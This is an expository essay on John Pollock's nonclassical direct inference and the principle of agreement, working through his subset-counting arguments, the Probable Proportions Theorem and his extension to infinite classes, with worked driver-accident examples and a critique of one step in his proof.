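# Pollock's nonclassical direct inference and the principle of agreement

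## Estimating a probability for a narrower class

Nonclassical direct inference is a rule for estimating a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose we know how common a feature is in a broad class but have no other relevant information about a narrower class within it. Under the rule, we may then provisionally expect the feature to be equally common in the narrower class. John L. Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, developed the rule from the 1980s onward and tried to justify it with a fact about counting subsets.

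Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, gives the example of a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, whose probability of having an auto accident within a year is 0.07. Hardly anyone would expect that probability to change on learning that the driver's girlfriend is named Martha. But presumably no insurer has collected statistics on drivers whose girlfriends are named Martha, so the 0.07 figure for this narrower class is expected rather than measured, and it needs some justification.

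Let A be the property of having an accident within the year, B the property of being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, and C the property of being such a driver with a girlfriend named Martha. We know that prob(A/B), the probability of A given B, is p = 0.07, and we want to estimate prob(A/C).

### What the probability calculus leaves open

If C is a small part of B, or its size is unknown, the probability calculus (the axioms of probability and whatever follows from them) allows prob(A/C) to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose B contains 100,000 drivers, of whom 7,000 have an accident (A) and 200 have a girlfriend named Martha (C). If all 200 are among the 7,000, prob(A/C) is 1, and the accident rate among the other drivers is about 6.8% instead of 7%. If all 200 are among the 93,000 who have no accident, prob(A/C) is 0. Every count in between is also consistent with the axioms. The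 range would narrow only if we knew that C made up a large share of B. For example, if half of the drivers had a girlfriend named Martha, their accident rate could not exceed 14%, because only 7,000 drivers have accidents.

Pollock's conclusion that a traditional probability framework has no way to justify the 7% is a little too strong. A subjectivist, for whom probabilities are degrees of belief, can start from beliefs that already treat girlfriends' names as irrelevant to accidents and get 7% directly. But the justification then rests entirely on those starting beliefs, and anyone who asks why we should start with them is asking Pollock's question again.

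This gap is general. In *Probable Probabilities*, an earlier draft of the same work, Pollock (2007) notes that if one proposition has probability 0.7 and another 0.6, the probability calculus tells us only that the probability of both together lies between 0.3 and 0.6. To fix the probability of every combination of n simple propositions, we would need on the order of 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 propositions that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, so nobody stores them all. Pollock calls this the problem of sparse probability knowledge. He infers that people must produce estimates as they need them, by some kind of reasoning other than deduction from the axioms.

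In Pollock's example, a table holds 300 blocks, half of them greasy. Each block has a button that costs two dollars to push and activates a robot arm. The arm always removes a dry block but removes a greasy one with probability 0.01, and each block removed earns a hundred dollars. There are 300 chances to push a button. Most people quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once. But a complete set of probabilities for the problem has more than 2³⁰⁰ entries, because it needs separate entries for every possible set of blocks still on the table. Yet the description above is short, and it mentions only kinds of block, not individual blocks.

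### Probabilities about kinds and about cases

That contrast is between generic and singular probability. A generic probability relates two properties and concerns no particular individual, such as the probability that an adult male of Slavic descent is lactose intolerant. A singular probability attaches to a proposition, for instance that Herman, who is an adult male of Slavic descent, is lactose intolerant. Herman's doctor wants the singular probability. The usual notation is lower-case prob for the generic kind and PROB for the singular. The 2007 draft calls them "indefinite" and "definite", terms Pollock later dropped because he had never liked them. In the Maryland example, both the known figure and the unknown one are generic because neither is about an individual driver.

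Pollock interprets generic probabilities as what he calls nomic probabilities, from the Greek word for law. On this interpretation, prob(A/B) is the proportion of physically possible Bs that are A. The simplest theory instead identifies a generic probability with a frequency among actual things. Suppose someone flips a fair coin once and then melts it down. The actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but the probability of heads was surely one half. The nomic probability is one half because half of the coin's physically possible flips land heads, however many flips ever take place.

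Strictly, a "physically possible B" is a pair consisting of a possible world that obeys all the actual laws of physics and a thing that has property B in that world. The same man can therefore appear in many pairs, as a Maryland driver in some worlds and a Nebraska dentist in others. There are infinitely many such pairs, so nobody can find the proportion by counting. Pollock postulates a proportion function for infinite sets that obeys the same algebra as ordinary ratios for finite sets, and he leaves particular values, such as 0.07, to be estimated by the usual statistical methods.

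The laws of nature also determine what counts as a narrower class. C is a subproperty of B if the laws guarantee that everything that is C is also B. For example, being made of copper is a subproperty of being made of metal. Even if every man with a girlfriend named Martha happened to own a Ford, having such a girlfriend would not be a subproperty of owning a Ford, because no law of nature guarantees that such men own Fords.

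### Reasons that further information can override

The conclusion about the Marthas rests on a defeasible reason, meaning one that supports a conclusion until further information overrides it, so Pollock does not intend the conclusion to be certain. Pollock's essay *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an everyday example. I am justified in expecting my keys to fall when I let go of them because released things usually fall, even though that generalization does not strictly imply that my keys will.

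The reasoning about the keys follows the statistical syllogism. If most Gs are F and this thing is a G, we have a defeasible reason to believe that this thing is F. Pollock's exact version requires that prob(F/G) be above 0.5 and that F be "projectible" with respect to G, which roughly means that the two properties are of a sort that supports generalization. The reason gets stronger as the probability rises. His example is a newspaper report that the president is visiting Guatemala. We believe it because we think reports of this type in papers of this type are mostly true, even though we don't believe everything in the paper.

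A defeater is information that overrides a defeasible reason. Pollock first distinguished two kinds in work from 1970 and 1974. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. For example, if a newspaper reports that the president is in Guatemala, live television footage of the president in Washington is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. If we learn that the paper's Guatemala correspondent makes up his stories, the president may still be in Guatemala, but the report no longer gives us any reason to think so.

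The statistical syllogism and direct inference support different kinds of conclusions, though they are easy to confuse. Since 93% of the Maryland drivers get through the year without an accident, the statistical syllogism gives us a reason to believe that a particular driver will too. Direct inference gives a probability of 0.07 that he will have an accident. Pollock treats the statistical syllogism as the one basic principle of probabilistic reasoning and builds direct inference on top of it.

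### Direct inference from Reichenbach to Pollock

Classical direct inference takes the frequency of a property in a class as the probability that an individual member has it. In Thorn's example from *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, 5% of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, so the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Insurance pricing and medical diagnosis depend on such inferences. The difficulty is that Flint belongs to many classes (dogs, dachshunds, brown dogs), and the flea rate may differ between them.

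John Venn had the main elements of an answer in 1866, but the standard statement is Hans Reichenbach's. In his *Theory of Probability* (1949), he advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. If we know the rates for both dogs and dachshunds, we should use the rate for dachshunds. As Thorn explains, this rule doesn't settle which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, that Flint is both, and that we have no figures for dogs that are both. Reichenbach advised forming no judgment in such cases.

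By Pollock's account, Henry Kyburg's *Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974) was the first attempt to give direct inference firm logical foundations. Kyburg found a further problem with always using the narrowest class, because the narrowest class that contains Flint contains only Flint. We know that the frequency of fleas in that class is either 0 or 1, and this useless knowledge would replace the 5%. Kyburg's remedy was to state every frequency as an interval, and to prefer the narrower class only if its interval does not contain the interval for the broader one. In Thorn's illustration, 25% of Californians have a university degree, and we can place the figure for southern Californians only between 10% and 40%. Since that interval contains 25%, we may apply the 25% to a particular southern Californian. The interval for the class of Flint alone runs from 0 to 1, so it contains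 every other interval and never overrides the frequency for a broader class.

Pollock took over Kyburg's project and made it more epistemological. His paper *A theory of direct inference* (1983) made Reichenbach's principles more precise. "Foundations for direct inference" (1984) contained a restricted form of the principle of agreement, the counting fact on which the rest depends. Pollock presented the full theory in the book *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990) and, according to his own list of publications, summarized much of it in a 1992 *Synthese* article. The May 2007 draft of "Probable Probabilities" derives a family of such rules from theorems about finite sets, and *Synthese* published the final version in 2011, after his death. In a shorter version of that paper, Pollock concedes that his 1990 defense of nonclassical direct inference was complex and says that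 he can now derive the rule very simply, so the late papers are the better place to examine it.

### Why the class-to-class rule comes first

Pollock treats the inference from a class to a narrower class as basic, and the inference from a class to an individual as an extension of it. Part of his motive is the problem of sparse knowledge. Theories of direct inference had promised to solve this problem by storing a modest number of generic probabilities and deriving singular ones as needed. Pollock replies that we never have enough generic probabilities. We know the rate for B, or for some other broad class, but we need the rate for a combination of properties that nobody has studied. That rate is itself a generic probability, so only a rule for inferring generic probabilities from other generic probabilities can supply it.

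He also has a technical reason, which is that the classical rule follows from the nonclassical one once we define singular probability suitably. Let K be the conjunction of everything the person making the estimate knows. Pollock defines PROB(P) as the proportion of the physically possible worlds in which K is true that are also worlds in which P is true. It follows that

PROB(Flint has fleas) = prob(x has fleas / x is Flint, and K).

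The right-hand side is generic in form, because x is a variable, though only one dog can fit the description. We could not estimate its value from a sample. But if K includes the fact that Flint is a dog, then "being Flint, while K is true" is a subproperty of "being a dog", so we can treat the individual as a very narrow class and expect 0.05 by the nonclassical rule. Kyburg's difficulty about the class of Flint alone does not arise in the same way, because the proportion is now taken over infinitely many possible situations, and Flint has fleas in only some of them.

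This has two consequences. First, singular probabilities depend on what the estimator knows, so two vets with different information about Flint can give different probabilities and both be right. Pollock accepts this and calls these probabilities mixed physical and epistemic. Second, and less comfortably, if the nonclassical rule fails, his derivation of the classical rule, which insurers and doctors use every day, also fails.

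### The principle of agreement

Nearly all large subproperties of B have almost the same proportion of A as B itself. This is the principle of agreement, and it supports the nonclassical rule. One subclass of the 100,000 drivers contains only men who have accidents and another only men who do not, but large subclasses in which about 7% have accidents vastly outnumber these. It takes five steps to get from the principle to an estimate for the boyfriends of Marthas.

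1. Prove the principle for finite classes, by counting how many subclasses there are of each composition.
2. Extend it to infinite classes, since there are infinitely many physically possible drivers.
3. Apply the statistical syllogism to properties instead of things. Nearly all subproperties of B agree with B about A, and C is a subproperty of B, so we have a defeasible reason to expect that prob(A/C) is 0.07.
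4. Check for defeaters, for example a different accident rate in some class that lies between B and C.
5. Decide whether we may treat C as a typical subproperty in the first place. The count in the first step gives every subclass equal weight, whereas people single out classes because something about them has caught their interest.

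## Counting the subsets of a finite class

Pollock's counting argument begins with a question about size. Imagine a set of 10,000,000 objects from which someone is about to select a subset, and suppose we have to guess how many members the subset will have. Most people would protest that nobody can tell, because a subset can have any number of members from 0 to 10,000,000. But Pollock points out that if we answer "approximately 5,000,000", we will almost certainly be right, because far more subsets have about that size than any other. By his figures, 99% of the subsets differ in size from 5,000,000 by less than 0.08%. (The guess is safe only if the person is as likely to pick one subset as another.)

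We can check the figure by comparing subsets with coin flips. We specify a subset by marking each object "in" or "out". With n objects there are 2ⁿ ways of doing this, and each matches one possible sequence of n coin flips, with heads for "in". Subset sizes therefore have the same distribution as the number of heads in n flips of a fair coin. The average is n/2, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is half the square root of n. For 10,000,000 objects the standard deviation is about 1,581. In a bell-shaped distribution, 99% of cases lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the average, which here is about 4,073 members either way. That is 0.081% of 5,000,000, so Pollock's figure is correct apart from rounding.

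A set of n objects has n!/(r!(n−r)!) subsets with exactly r members, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. This expression is read as "n choose r". A set of 100 objects has one subset with no members, 100 with one member, 4,950 with two, and about 10²⁹ with fifty. Pollock plots these numbers for sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 objects, and the curve narrows until it looks like a needle. The standard deviation of subset size grows from 5 to 16 to 50 members, but as a share of the whole set it falls from 5% to 1.6% to 0.5%.

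In the 2007 draft, Pollock proves this by comparing the peak of the curve with points away from it. Let d be a distance from the middle, measured as a share of n. Subsets of the middle size outnumber subsets whose size is dn away by a factor of roughly (1+2d) to the power dn, or more. If d is 0.01, the factor is about 7 for a set of 10,000 objects and about 10⁸⁶ for a set of 1,000,000. Pollock stops there, but the proof must also show that the subsets of all sizes outside a given margin together make up a small share of all subsets. This holds for large n because there are only n+1 possible sizes, and the factor grows exponentially with n and eventually far exceeds that number.

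### From size to composition

The principle of agreement concerns what a subset is made of. Let B be a finite class with n members, and let a share p of them be A. The finite principle of agreement is as follows:

*For any margin δ and any share of exceptions ε, both greater than zero, there is a number N such that if B has more than N members, at least 1−ε of its subsets have a proportion of A within δ of p.*

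The order matters here. First we choose how close a match we want and how many exceptions we will put up with, and only then do we find out how large B has to be. The principle does not promise that every subset agrees with B, or that any particular subset agrees exactly. (The empty subset has no proportion of anything, so we leave it out.)

Pollock's statement is more general. He starts with a universe of objects and lets A, B and C all vary within it, provided that C is a subset of B and a proportion p of B's members are in A. Keeping A and B fixed and varying only C is simpler. His version follows from this simpler one because, in a large universe, B is large in nearly all the combinations he counts.

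To prove the principle, we split B into its pn members that are A and its (1−p)n members that are not. To form a subset, we choose some As and some non-As, and neither choice restricts the other. The number of subsets with i As and j non-As is therefore

(pn choose i) × ((1−p)n choose j).

The first factor is largest when i is half of pn, and the second when j is half of (1−p)n. So the most common kind of subset contains half of the As and half of the non-As. It has pn/2 As among n/2 members, which gives i/(i+j) = p.

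We apply the result about sizes separately to the As and the non-As. Nearly all subsets of B contain close to half of the As, and nearly all contain close to half of the non-As. The share of subsets that fail either condition is at most the sum of two very small shares, so nearly all subsets meet both, and the proportion of A in such a subset must be close to p. Suppose that the number of As in a subset differs from half of all the As by at most a fraction h of that half, and likewise for the non-As. Then the proportion of A in the subset differs from p by at most 2p(1−p)h/(1−h). For a margin of 0.01, it is enough for both numbers to be within about 2% of half, whatever p is.

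A typical subset of the 100,000 Maryland drivers contains about 3,500 of the 7,000 men who have accidents, give or take 42, and about 46,500 of the others, give or take 152. Its accident rate is very close to 7%. About 99% of all subsets have a rate between 6.8% and 7.2%.

There are still many exceptions. Any selection from the 7,000 men who have accidents is a subset with a rate of 100%, and there are about 10²¹⁰⁷ of these. But they make up only one in 2⁹³⁰⁰⁰ of all subsets, because each must leave out all the other 93,000 drivers. Pollock's general formula is that if some part of B contains a share s of B's n members, only one subset in 2 to the power (1−s)n lies wholly inside that part.

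### The rate of convergence

Pollock proves that a suitable N exists but does not calculate how large it is. The proof above lets us do so. The number of As in a subset varies around pn/2 with a standard deviation of half the square root of pn, which is a relative error of 1/√(pn). For the non-As the relative error is 1/√((1−p)n). To a good approximation, the proportion of A in the subset moves away from p by p(1−p) times the difference between the two errors. The errors are independent, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, and the variance of the proportion is

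p²(1−p)² × [1/(pn) + 1/((1−p)n)] = p(1−p)/n.

The spread over all subsets is therefore about the square root of p(1−p)/n. If 70% of B is A, the spread is about 0.046 when B has 100 members and 0.0046 when it has 10,000.

For 99% of subsets to come within 0.01 of 70%, B needs about 14,000 members. Reducing the margin to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many, or about 1.4 million. Reducing the share of exceptions requires a much smaller increase. With the margin still at 0.01, B needs about 50,000 members for only one subset in a million to fall outside it, instead of one in a hundred.

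These figures are for all subsets taken together, and nearly all subsets contain about half of B. The class we want to know about may be much smaller. Suppose we look only at subsets with exactly k members. The most common composition is still the one that matches B. If we swap one non-A for an A, the number of subsets with the resulting composition is larger than before as long as the proportion of A was below about p, and smaller once it was above. But the spread is different. By a standard result on sampling without replacement, the variance of the proportion is

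p(1−p)/k × (n−k)/(n−1).

The second factor is close to 1 for small subsets, so it matters only when the subset makes up a large part of B. It falls to 0 when the subset is B itself. When k is half of n, the factor is about one half, so the formula again gives about p(1−p)/n. The table below shows the spread for p = 0.7.

| Members of B | All subsets | 100-member subsets | Ten-member subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
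| 100 | 0.046 | 0 (only B itself) | 0.138 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.046 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00046 | 0.046 | 0.145 |

In the first column of figures, the spread shrinks as B grows, but in the last column it rises slightly. However large B is, only about 27% of its ten-member subsets have exactly seven As, and about 70% have six, seven or eight. In about 15% of them, at most half the members are A.

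### A class of four

A very small class shows how much the principle depends on the size of the class. Suppose B contains four drivers. Ed and Frank have an accident and Greg and Hal do not, so p is one half. B has 15 non-empty subsets.

| Share with an accident | Subsets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greg; Hal; Greg and Hal | 3 |
| 1/3 | Ed, Greg and Hal; Frank, Greg and Hal | 2 |
| 1/2 | Ed and Greg; Ed and Hal; Frank and Greg; Frank and Hal; all four | 5 |
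| 2/3 | Ed, Frank and Greg; Ed, Frank and Hal | 2 |
| 1 | Ed; Frank; Ed and Frank | 3 |

Only five of the 15 subsets have the same rate as B, and one of those five is B itself. Six have a rate of 0 or 1, the furthest possible from one half. This case alone gives no reason to believe that subsets tend to agree with the class they come from.

The share of exact matches falls as B grows, because a larger class allows many more possible proportions and the subsets spread out over them. If half of B is A, exact matches make up a third of the subsets when B has four members, about 8% when it has 100, and about 0.8% when it has 10,000. The share of near matches, however, grows. Subsets within five percentage points of one half make up a third of the total when B has four members, about two thirds when it has 100, and all but a minute fraction when it has 10,000. The principle of agreement would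 therefore be false without its margin δ.

### How large a subset has to be

A one-member subset cannot agree with B unless p is 0 or 1, because the proportion of A's in it can only be 0 or 1. If B is the class of drivers, the accident rate in every one-member subset differs from the rate in B by at least seven percentage points. Slightly larger subsets have a similar problem, because the proportion in a subset with k members must be a multiple of 1/k. No three-member subset comes within 0.1 of one half, since the possible proportions are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Among ten-member subsets of the 100,000 drivers, about 48% have an accident rate of 0 and about 36% have a rate of 10%.

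"Large" therefore has to refer to the number of members in a subset, not to its share of B. Two drivers out of four are half of the class, but we learn little from them. A subset of 5,000 drivers out of a billion is a negligible part of the class, yet about 99% of the subsets of that size have an accident rate within one percentage point of 7%. In the class of 100,000, roughly 4,100 members are enough for the same result.

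The subset size needed also depends on p, because a fixed margin can make the agreement look better than it is when p is small. Suppose that one member of B in 10,000 is A. About 90% of the 1,000-member subsets then contain no A. These subsets agree with B to within 0.0001, but anyone who relied on one of them would conclude that the feature never occurs. For rare features, the margin should be small compared with p, which requires larger subsets.

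The finite principle is hard to apply to the supposed 200 men with a girlfriend named Martha. The 100,000 drivers have about 10³⁰¹⁰³ subsets, and only about 10⁶²⁵ of them have 200 members. Nearly all subsets would agree with B even if every 200-member subset disagreed, so the fact that nearly all agree gives us no information by itself about classes of that size. For those we need the formula for fixed k, which gives an average of 14 accidents among the 200 men and a standard deviation of 3.6. Roughly 95% of the 200-member subsets have an accident rate between 3.5% and 10.5%. This supports 7% as the best single estimate, but with much less precision than the count over all subsets seemed to offer. Pollock's theory concerns the infinitely many physically possible boyfriends of Marthas, so the imprecision will disappear if the count can be extended to infinite classes.

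### Pollock's general method

Pollock wanted to handle problems with several classes and several known proportions, where the shortcut of halving the As and the non-As is unavailable. His method first finds the most common arrangement of the members and then shows that nearly all arrangements are close to it. The principle of agreement illustrates this method.

Suppose that A takes up a share p of B and that C takes up a share c. We do not know x, the share of B that is both A and C. These two properties divide B into four groups:

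- both A and C, with share x
- A but not C, with share p−x
- C but not A, with share c−x
- neither, with share 1−p−c+x

Multiplying each share by n gives the number of members in each group. The number of ways to sort n members into groups of given sizes is n! divided by the product of the factorials of those sizes. Pollock calls this the Product Theorem. Since n! doesn't depend on x, the most common arrangement is the one with the smallest product of the four factorials.

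To find it, we increase the number of members that are both A and C by one, while keeping A and C at their fixed sizes. The first and last groups then gain a member each, and the two in the middle lose one each. When a group gains a member, its factorial is multiplied by the group's new size, and when it loses one, its factorial is divided by the old size. At the minimum, a change of one member makes almost no difference to the product, so in a large class the gains and losses have to balance:

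x(1−p−c+x) = (p−x)(c−x).

Pollock's *Probabilities for AI* (2009) includes a computer-generated proof that arrives at this equation with different variable names. Multiplying out both sides gives x − px − cx + x² on the left and pc − px − cx + x² on the right. The shared terms cancel, leaving x = pc, so the share of C that is A, x/c, equals p.

We can check this using the drivers. In the solution, 14 men have both an accident and a girlfriend named Martha, 6,986 have only the accident, 186 have only the girlfriend and 92,814 have neither. The equation requires 14 × 92,814 to equal 6,986 × 186, and both products are 1,299,396.

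The result x = pc is also the definition of statistical independence, where the share that has both properties is the product of the separate shares. Expecting C to agree with B about A is therefore the same as expecting A and C to be independent within B, as long as C's share of B is not zero. Pollock emphasizes this because he found that many people willingly assumed independence when they had no evidence against it but resisted nonclassical direct inference. If he is right about the equivalence, as the simple algebra suggests, they cannot consistently accept one and reject the other.

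The most common arrangement might be only slightly more common than the others, so we still have to show that the others are rare. Pollock divides the number of arrangements at the value of x that has the most by the number at some other value. For a large class, this ratio is roughly a fixed number raised to the power n. He uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to prove that the fixed number is greater than 1, so the ratio grows without limit as n increases.

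For example, suppose that A and C each contain half of B's members. The most common arrangement then has four equal groups, with half of C in A. The fixed number for comparing this with an arrangement in which 60% of C is in A is only about 1.02. Even so, the equal arrangement is about 7 times as common when B has 100 members, more than 500 million times as common when it has 1,000, and about 10⁸⁷ times as common when it has 10,000.

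The same reasoning leads to what Pollock calls the Probable Proportions Theorem. Take any finite list of subsets of a large class and a finite list of linear constraints on them. A linear constraint either gives the value of a proportion ("7% of B is A") or relates several proportions by a linear equation. For instance, the share of B that is A or C equals the share that is A plus the share that is C, minus the share that is both. Let P and Q be any two combinations of the subsets, such as "A and C" or "B but not A". According to the theorem, there is a single number r such that the share of Q that is P is approximately r in nearly all the ways of choosing subsets that satisfy the constraints. "Nearly all" and "approximately" have the same meaning as in the principle of agreement, with a margin, a share of exceptions and a sufficiently large class. The principle of agreement is the special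 case in which r equals p.

The method is familiar from statistical physics. For large n, the logarithm of the number of arrangements is proportional to the entropy of the group sizes, so Pollock is in effect looking for the group sizes with the greatest entropy that the constraints allow.

A practical advantage is that a computer can do the work, since each unknown yields one equation like the one above and a program only has to solve them together. Pollock found that Mathematica and Maple, two standard algebra packages, were not effective at this, so he wrote his own program in LISP. It also prints a human-readable proof, and it can solve the equations numerically when they have no exact solution. One of his rules, which combines two known rates into a third, had taken him six months to find and prove by hand, and the program proved it in seconds.

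In the shorter version of his paper, Pollock emphasizes that the theorem belongs to set theory and uses none of his assumptions about infinite classes. He concludes that the mathematics "is not philosophically questionable". That seems right, since the doubt about giving every subset equal weight is about how the theorem is applied, not how it is proved.

Pollock's 2007 draft and the version in *Synthese* require only that the constraints be consistent with the probability calculus. But some consistent constraints cannot hold in any finite class, which leaves no arrangements to count. For example, no finite class has exactly 1/√2 of its members in A, because the share is always a ratio of two whole numbers. Pollock therefore limits the theorem to "finitely unbounded" constraints, which means that for any number, some finite class offers at least that many ways of satisfying them. For the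 principle of agreement, p must then be a rational number. Pollock was convinced that the restriction was inessential but admitted that he was unsure how to justify dropping it. The restriction doesn't affect the accident rate of 0.07, which can hold exactly in any class whose size is a multiple of 100.

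## Extending the count to infinitely many possible cases

The counting argument covers finite classes, but a nomic probability is a proportion of possible cases, which Pollock takes to be infinite in number. Infinitely many possible drivers have an accident and infinitely many do not, so we can't get 7%, or any other proportion, by dividing one count by the other. Putting the cases in order helps only if we have a reason to prefer one order. For example, if we go through the whole numbers in the usual order, about half of those we have passed at any point are even. If we go through them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only about a third are even, although this list also contains every number exactly once.

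Pollock assumes only that some proportion function exists for infinite classes and has certain formal properties. He doesn't try to define it, because he thinks it unlikely that anyone could pick out the right function without already relying on nomic probabilities.

### What Pollock assumes about proportions

The function gives ordinary ratios for finite classes. For infinite classes, Pollock assumes that it obeys the usual axioms of conditional probability. Proportions lie between 0 and 1, and the proportion of Bs that are A is 1 if every B is A. When two features exclude each other, their proportions add up. For example, if 5% of drivers have one accident and 2% have several, 7% have at least one. Proportions also multiply in stages, so if 10% of drivers own a sports car and 20% of those have an accident, 2% of drivers own a sports car and have an accident.

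The addition rule applies only to finitely many features at a time. Mathematicians usually assume that it also holds for an endless list of features, an assumption called countable additivity. Pollock rejects this assumption, citing a counterexample from his 2006 book, and notes that Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage, Reichenbach and Kyburg all questioned or rejected it too.

Pollock's other axioms rule out adding proportions over infinitely many cases for any infinite class whose members can be listed, such as the whole numbers. In a class of two, each member makes up one half. By the multiplication rule, any two members of a larger class must then have equal proportions. The proportions of a thousand members cannot add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/1000. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of members, so each member has proportion 0. Adding these proportions over the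 whole list would give the class a proportion of 0 in itself, when that proportion must be 1.

Pollock needs assumptions beyond the ordinary axioms. In the shorter version of his paper, he lists four, all of which are provable for finite classes.

- **Universality.** If every B is A, the proportion of Bs that are A is 1. This repeats one of the ordinary axioms.
- **The Finite Set Principle.** To find the proportion of N-member subsets that have some feature, we may count ordered selections of N different members instead. Ed and Frank have an accident and Greg and Hal do not, so four of the six pairs we can form from these men contain exactly one man who has an accident. If we also keep track of the order, it is eight pairs out of 12, which is the same proportion.
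- **The Crossproduct Principle.** Proportions multiply when we pair the members of one class with those of another. If 7% of drivers have an accident and 30% of cars are red, then 2.1% of all possible driver-and-car pairs combine a driver who has an accident with a red car.
- **The Projection Principle.** If a proportion lies within some range in every group, it lies within that range overall. If the accident rate is between 5% and 9% in every county of Maryland, it is between 5% and 9% in the state.

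Pollock often heard the objection that the Crossproduct Principle tacitly assumes statistical independence. He replies that the principle is about proportions, which for finite classes come from counting. The count pairs every driver with every car, whoever owns it, so the question of independence does not arise. This is right for finite classes, but proportions in infinite classes cannot be found by counting, so there the principle is a choice about how to weigh pairs. We make the same choice in ordinary probability theory when we treat two draws as independent. The choice is natural, but Pollock's reply does not prove that the principle holds for infinite classes.

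The Projection Principle needs more care, because averaging over infinitely many groups can give contradictory results. For example, suppose we want the proportion of pairs of whole numbers in which the second number is larger than the first. For any fixed first number, only finitely many numbers fail to exceed it, so the proportion is 1. For any fixed second number, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the proportion is 0. Applying the principle both ways would make the overall proportion both 1 and 0. Pollock's wording seems to avoid this, because it covers only features of one member of the pair, and "larger than" concerns both. But his 2007 draft applies the principle to the share that one set takes up of another, which also concerns both. His main proof can do without the principle. In the shorter version, he derives one line from it and never uses that line again.

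At the end of "The Principle of Agreement" (2007), Pollock grants that he is still making assumptions about infinite sets but calls them "quite abstemious". They are at least more modest than those of his 1990 book. By his account, the book endorsed two principles about generic probabilities that the 2007 draft does without, and used a less conservative version of the Projection Principle.

### A law of large numbers

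The first theorem Pollock derives from these assumptions is what he calls the Law of Large Numbers for Proportions. If the proportion of A's in an infinite class B is p, then the proportion of A's in nearly all sufficiently large finite subsets of B is close to p.

Samples of three possible drivers show how the proof works. By the Crossproduct Principle, the first two drivers have an accident and the third does not in 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.93 of all ordered triples, or about 0.46%. The driver without an accident could also come first or second, so about 1.4% of ordered triples contain exactly two drivers who have an accident. By the Finite Set Principle, the same is true of about 1.4% of three-member subsets. For samples of N members, the proportion with exactly i As is

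(N choose i) × pⁱ × (1−p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

This is also the probability of i heads in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The spread of the sample proportion is therefore the square root of p(1−p)/N. The formula for finite classes had a correction factor, which approaches 1 as B grows. Samples of about 4,300 possible drivers are large enough for 99% of them to have an accident rate within one percentage point of 7%.

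Pollock does not mention that the Crossproduct Principle covers all triples, including those that repeat a driver, whereas a three-member subset needs three different drivers. This difference should not affect his argument. Only about 3/n of the triples from a class of n members repeat a driver, so it is reasonable to treat the share as zero when the class is infinite.

### The Limit Principle

The law of large numbers is about finite samples, but the possible boyfriends of Marthas are an infinite subclass. Pollock reaches infinite subclasses through what he calls the Limit Principle for Proportions. If nearly all arrangements in large finite classes come close to some value, then in an infinite class the proportion of arrangements that come within any given margin of that value is 1. Applied to the principle of agreement, this gives:

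*If B is infinite and a proportion p of B is A, then for any margin δ greater than zero, the subsets of B whose proportion of A is within δ of p make up a proportion 1 of all subsets of B.*

The finite principle allowed a small share of exceptions, ε. In the infinite version that share is zero.

Pollock's argument for this has three steps. Let s be the unknown proportion of subsets of B that agree with B to within the margin.

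1. By the finite principle, at least 1−ε of the subsets of any sufficiently large finite part of B agree with that part.
2. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of subsets that agree is close to s in nearly all large finite parts of B.
3. Some finite parts must therefore fit both descriptions, so s cannot be much below 1−ε. Since we can make ε as small as we like, s is 1.

Step 2 does not follow from the law that Pollock proved. To find out about s, we have to apply the law to the class of all subsets of B. The law then implies that in nearly all large finite collections drawn from that class, the proportion of subsets that agree with B is close to s. But the subsets of a finite part of B are a very unusual collection. Each is finite and so makes up a proportion 0 of B, while nearly all subsets of B should make up about half of it. The law gives no reason to think that such a collection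 is representative. Pollock takes step 2 without comment in both versions of the paper.

The conclusion may still be true. One way to repair the proof would be to look at which members of a finite part an infinite subset contains. This would require the further assumption that infinite subsets contain every possible combination of those members equally often, as they would if a coin flip decided each membership. Averaging over subsets and over finite parts would also have to give the same answer in either order, which Pollock's axioms do not guarantee, as the pairs of whole numbers show.

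A complete proof would establish the infinite principle only for proportion functions that satisfy Pollock's assumptions, a condition the finite principle doesn't need. Pollock postulates that nomic probabilities come from such a proportion function and that there are infinitely many possible cases.

### From subsets to subproperties

Pollock next replaces subsets with subproperties. He treats two properties as the same if the laws of nature guarantee that exactly the same things have them, so each property corresponds to one set of possible cases. The infinite principle of agreement then becomes a statement about nomic probabilities. If prob(A/B) is p and X is a subproperty of B, the probability that prob(A/X) lies within any given margin of p is 1. This is a probability about probabilities, which is why Pollock called his paper "Probable Probabilities". (The step also assumes that properties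 are as varied as sets of possible cases. Whether the properties people ask about are typical of them is a separate question.)

The version in the 2007 draft also accounts for how common the properties are. It specifies what share of some broader background property A, B and C each make up, so it compares C only with subproperties that are equally common. This matters for the boyfriends of Marthas, who were supposed to make up only 0.2% of the drivers, far less than a typical subset. Among 100,000 drivers, the accident rates of subsets of that size have a spread of about 1.8 percentage points. If the share stays at 0.2%, the spread falls to about 0.18 points with ten million drivers and about 0.018 with a billion, and it would be zero in an infinite class.

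This does not help if C's share of B is zero, because only the empty subset of a finite class has a share of zero. Possible cases involving one particular dog, such as Flint, presumably make up a proportion 0 of all possible dogs. Pollock's derivation of the classical rule depends on such cases, and for them he has to rely on the count over all subproperties, whatever their share.

The principle also guarantees only approximate agreement, within any margin above zero. For example, the quantity 0.07 + 1/m, where m is a whole number from 1 upwards, is within 0.01 of 0.07 for all but the first 99 values of m, and within 0.0001 for all but the first 9,999. For any such margin, the proportion of values of m that put the quantity within it is therefore 1, yet no value makes the quantity exactly 0.07. Pollock notes that countable additivity would give exact agreement, because he could then add up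 the proportions of exceptions for an infinite series of shrinking margins and still get zero. He rejects countable additivity, so he keeps the margin in the principle.

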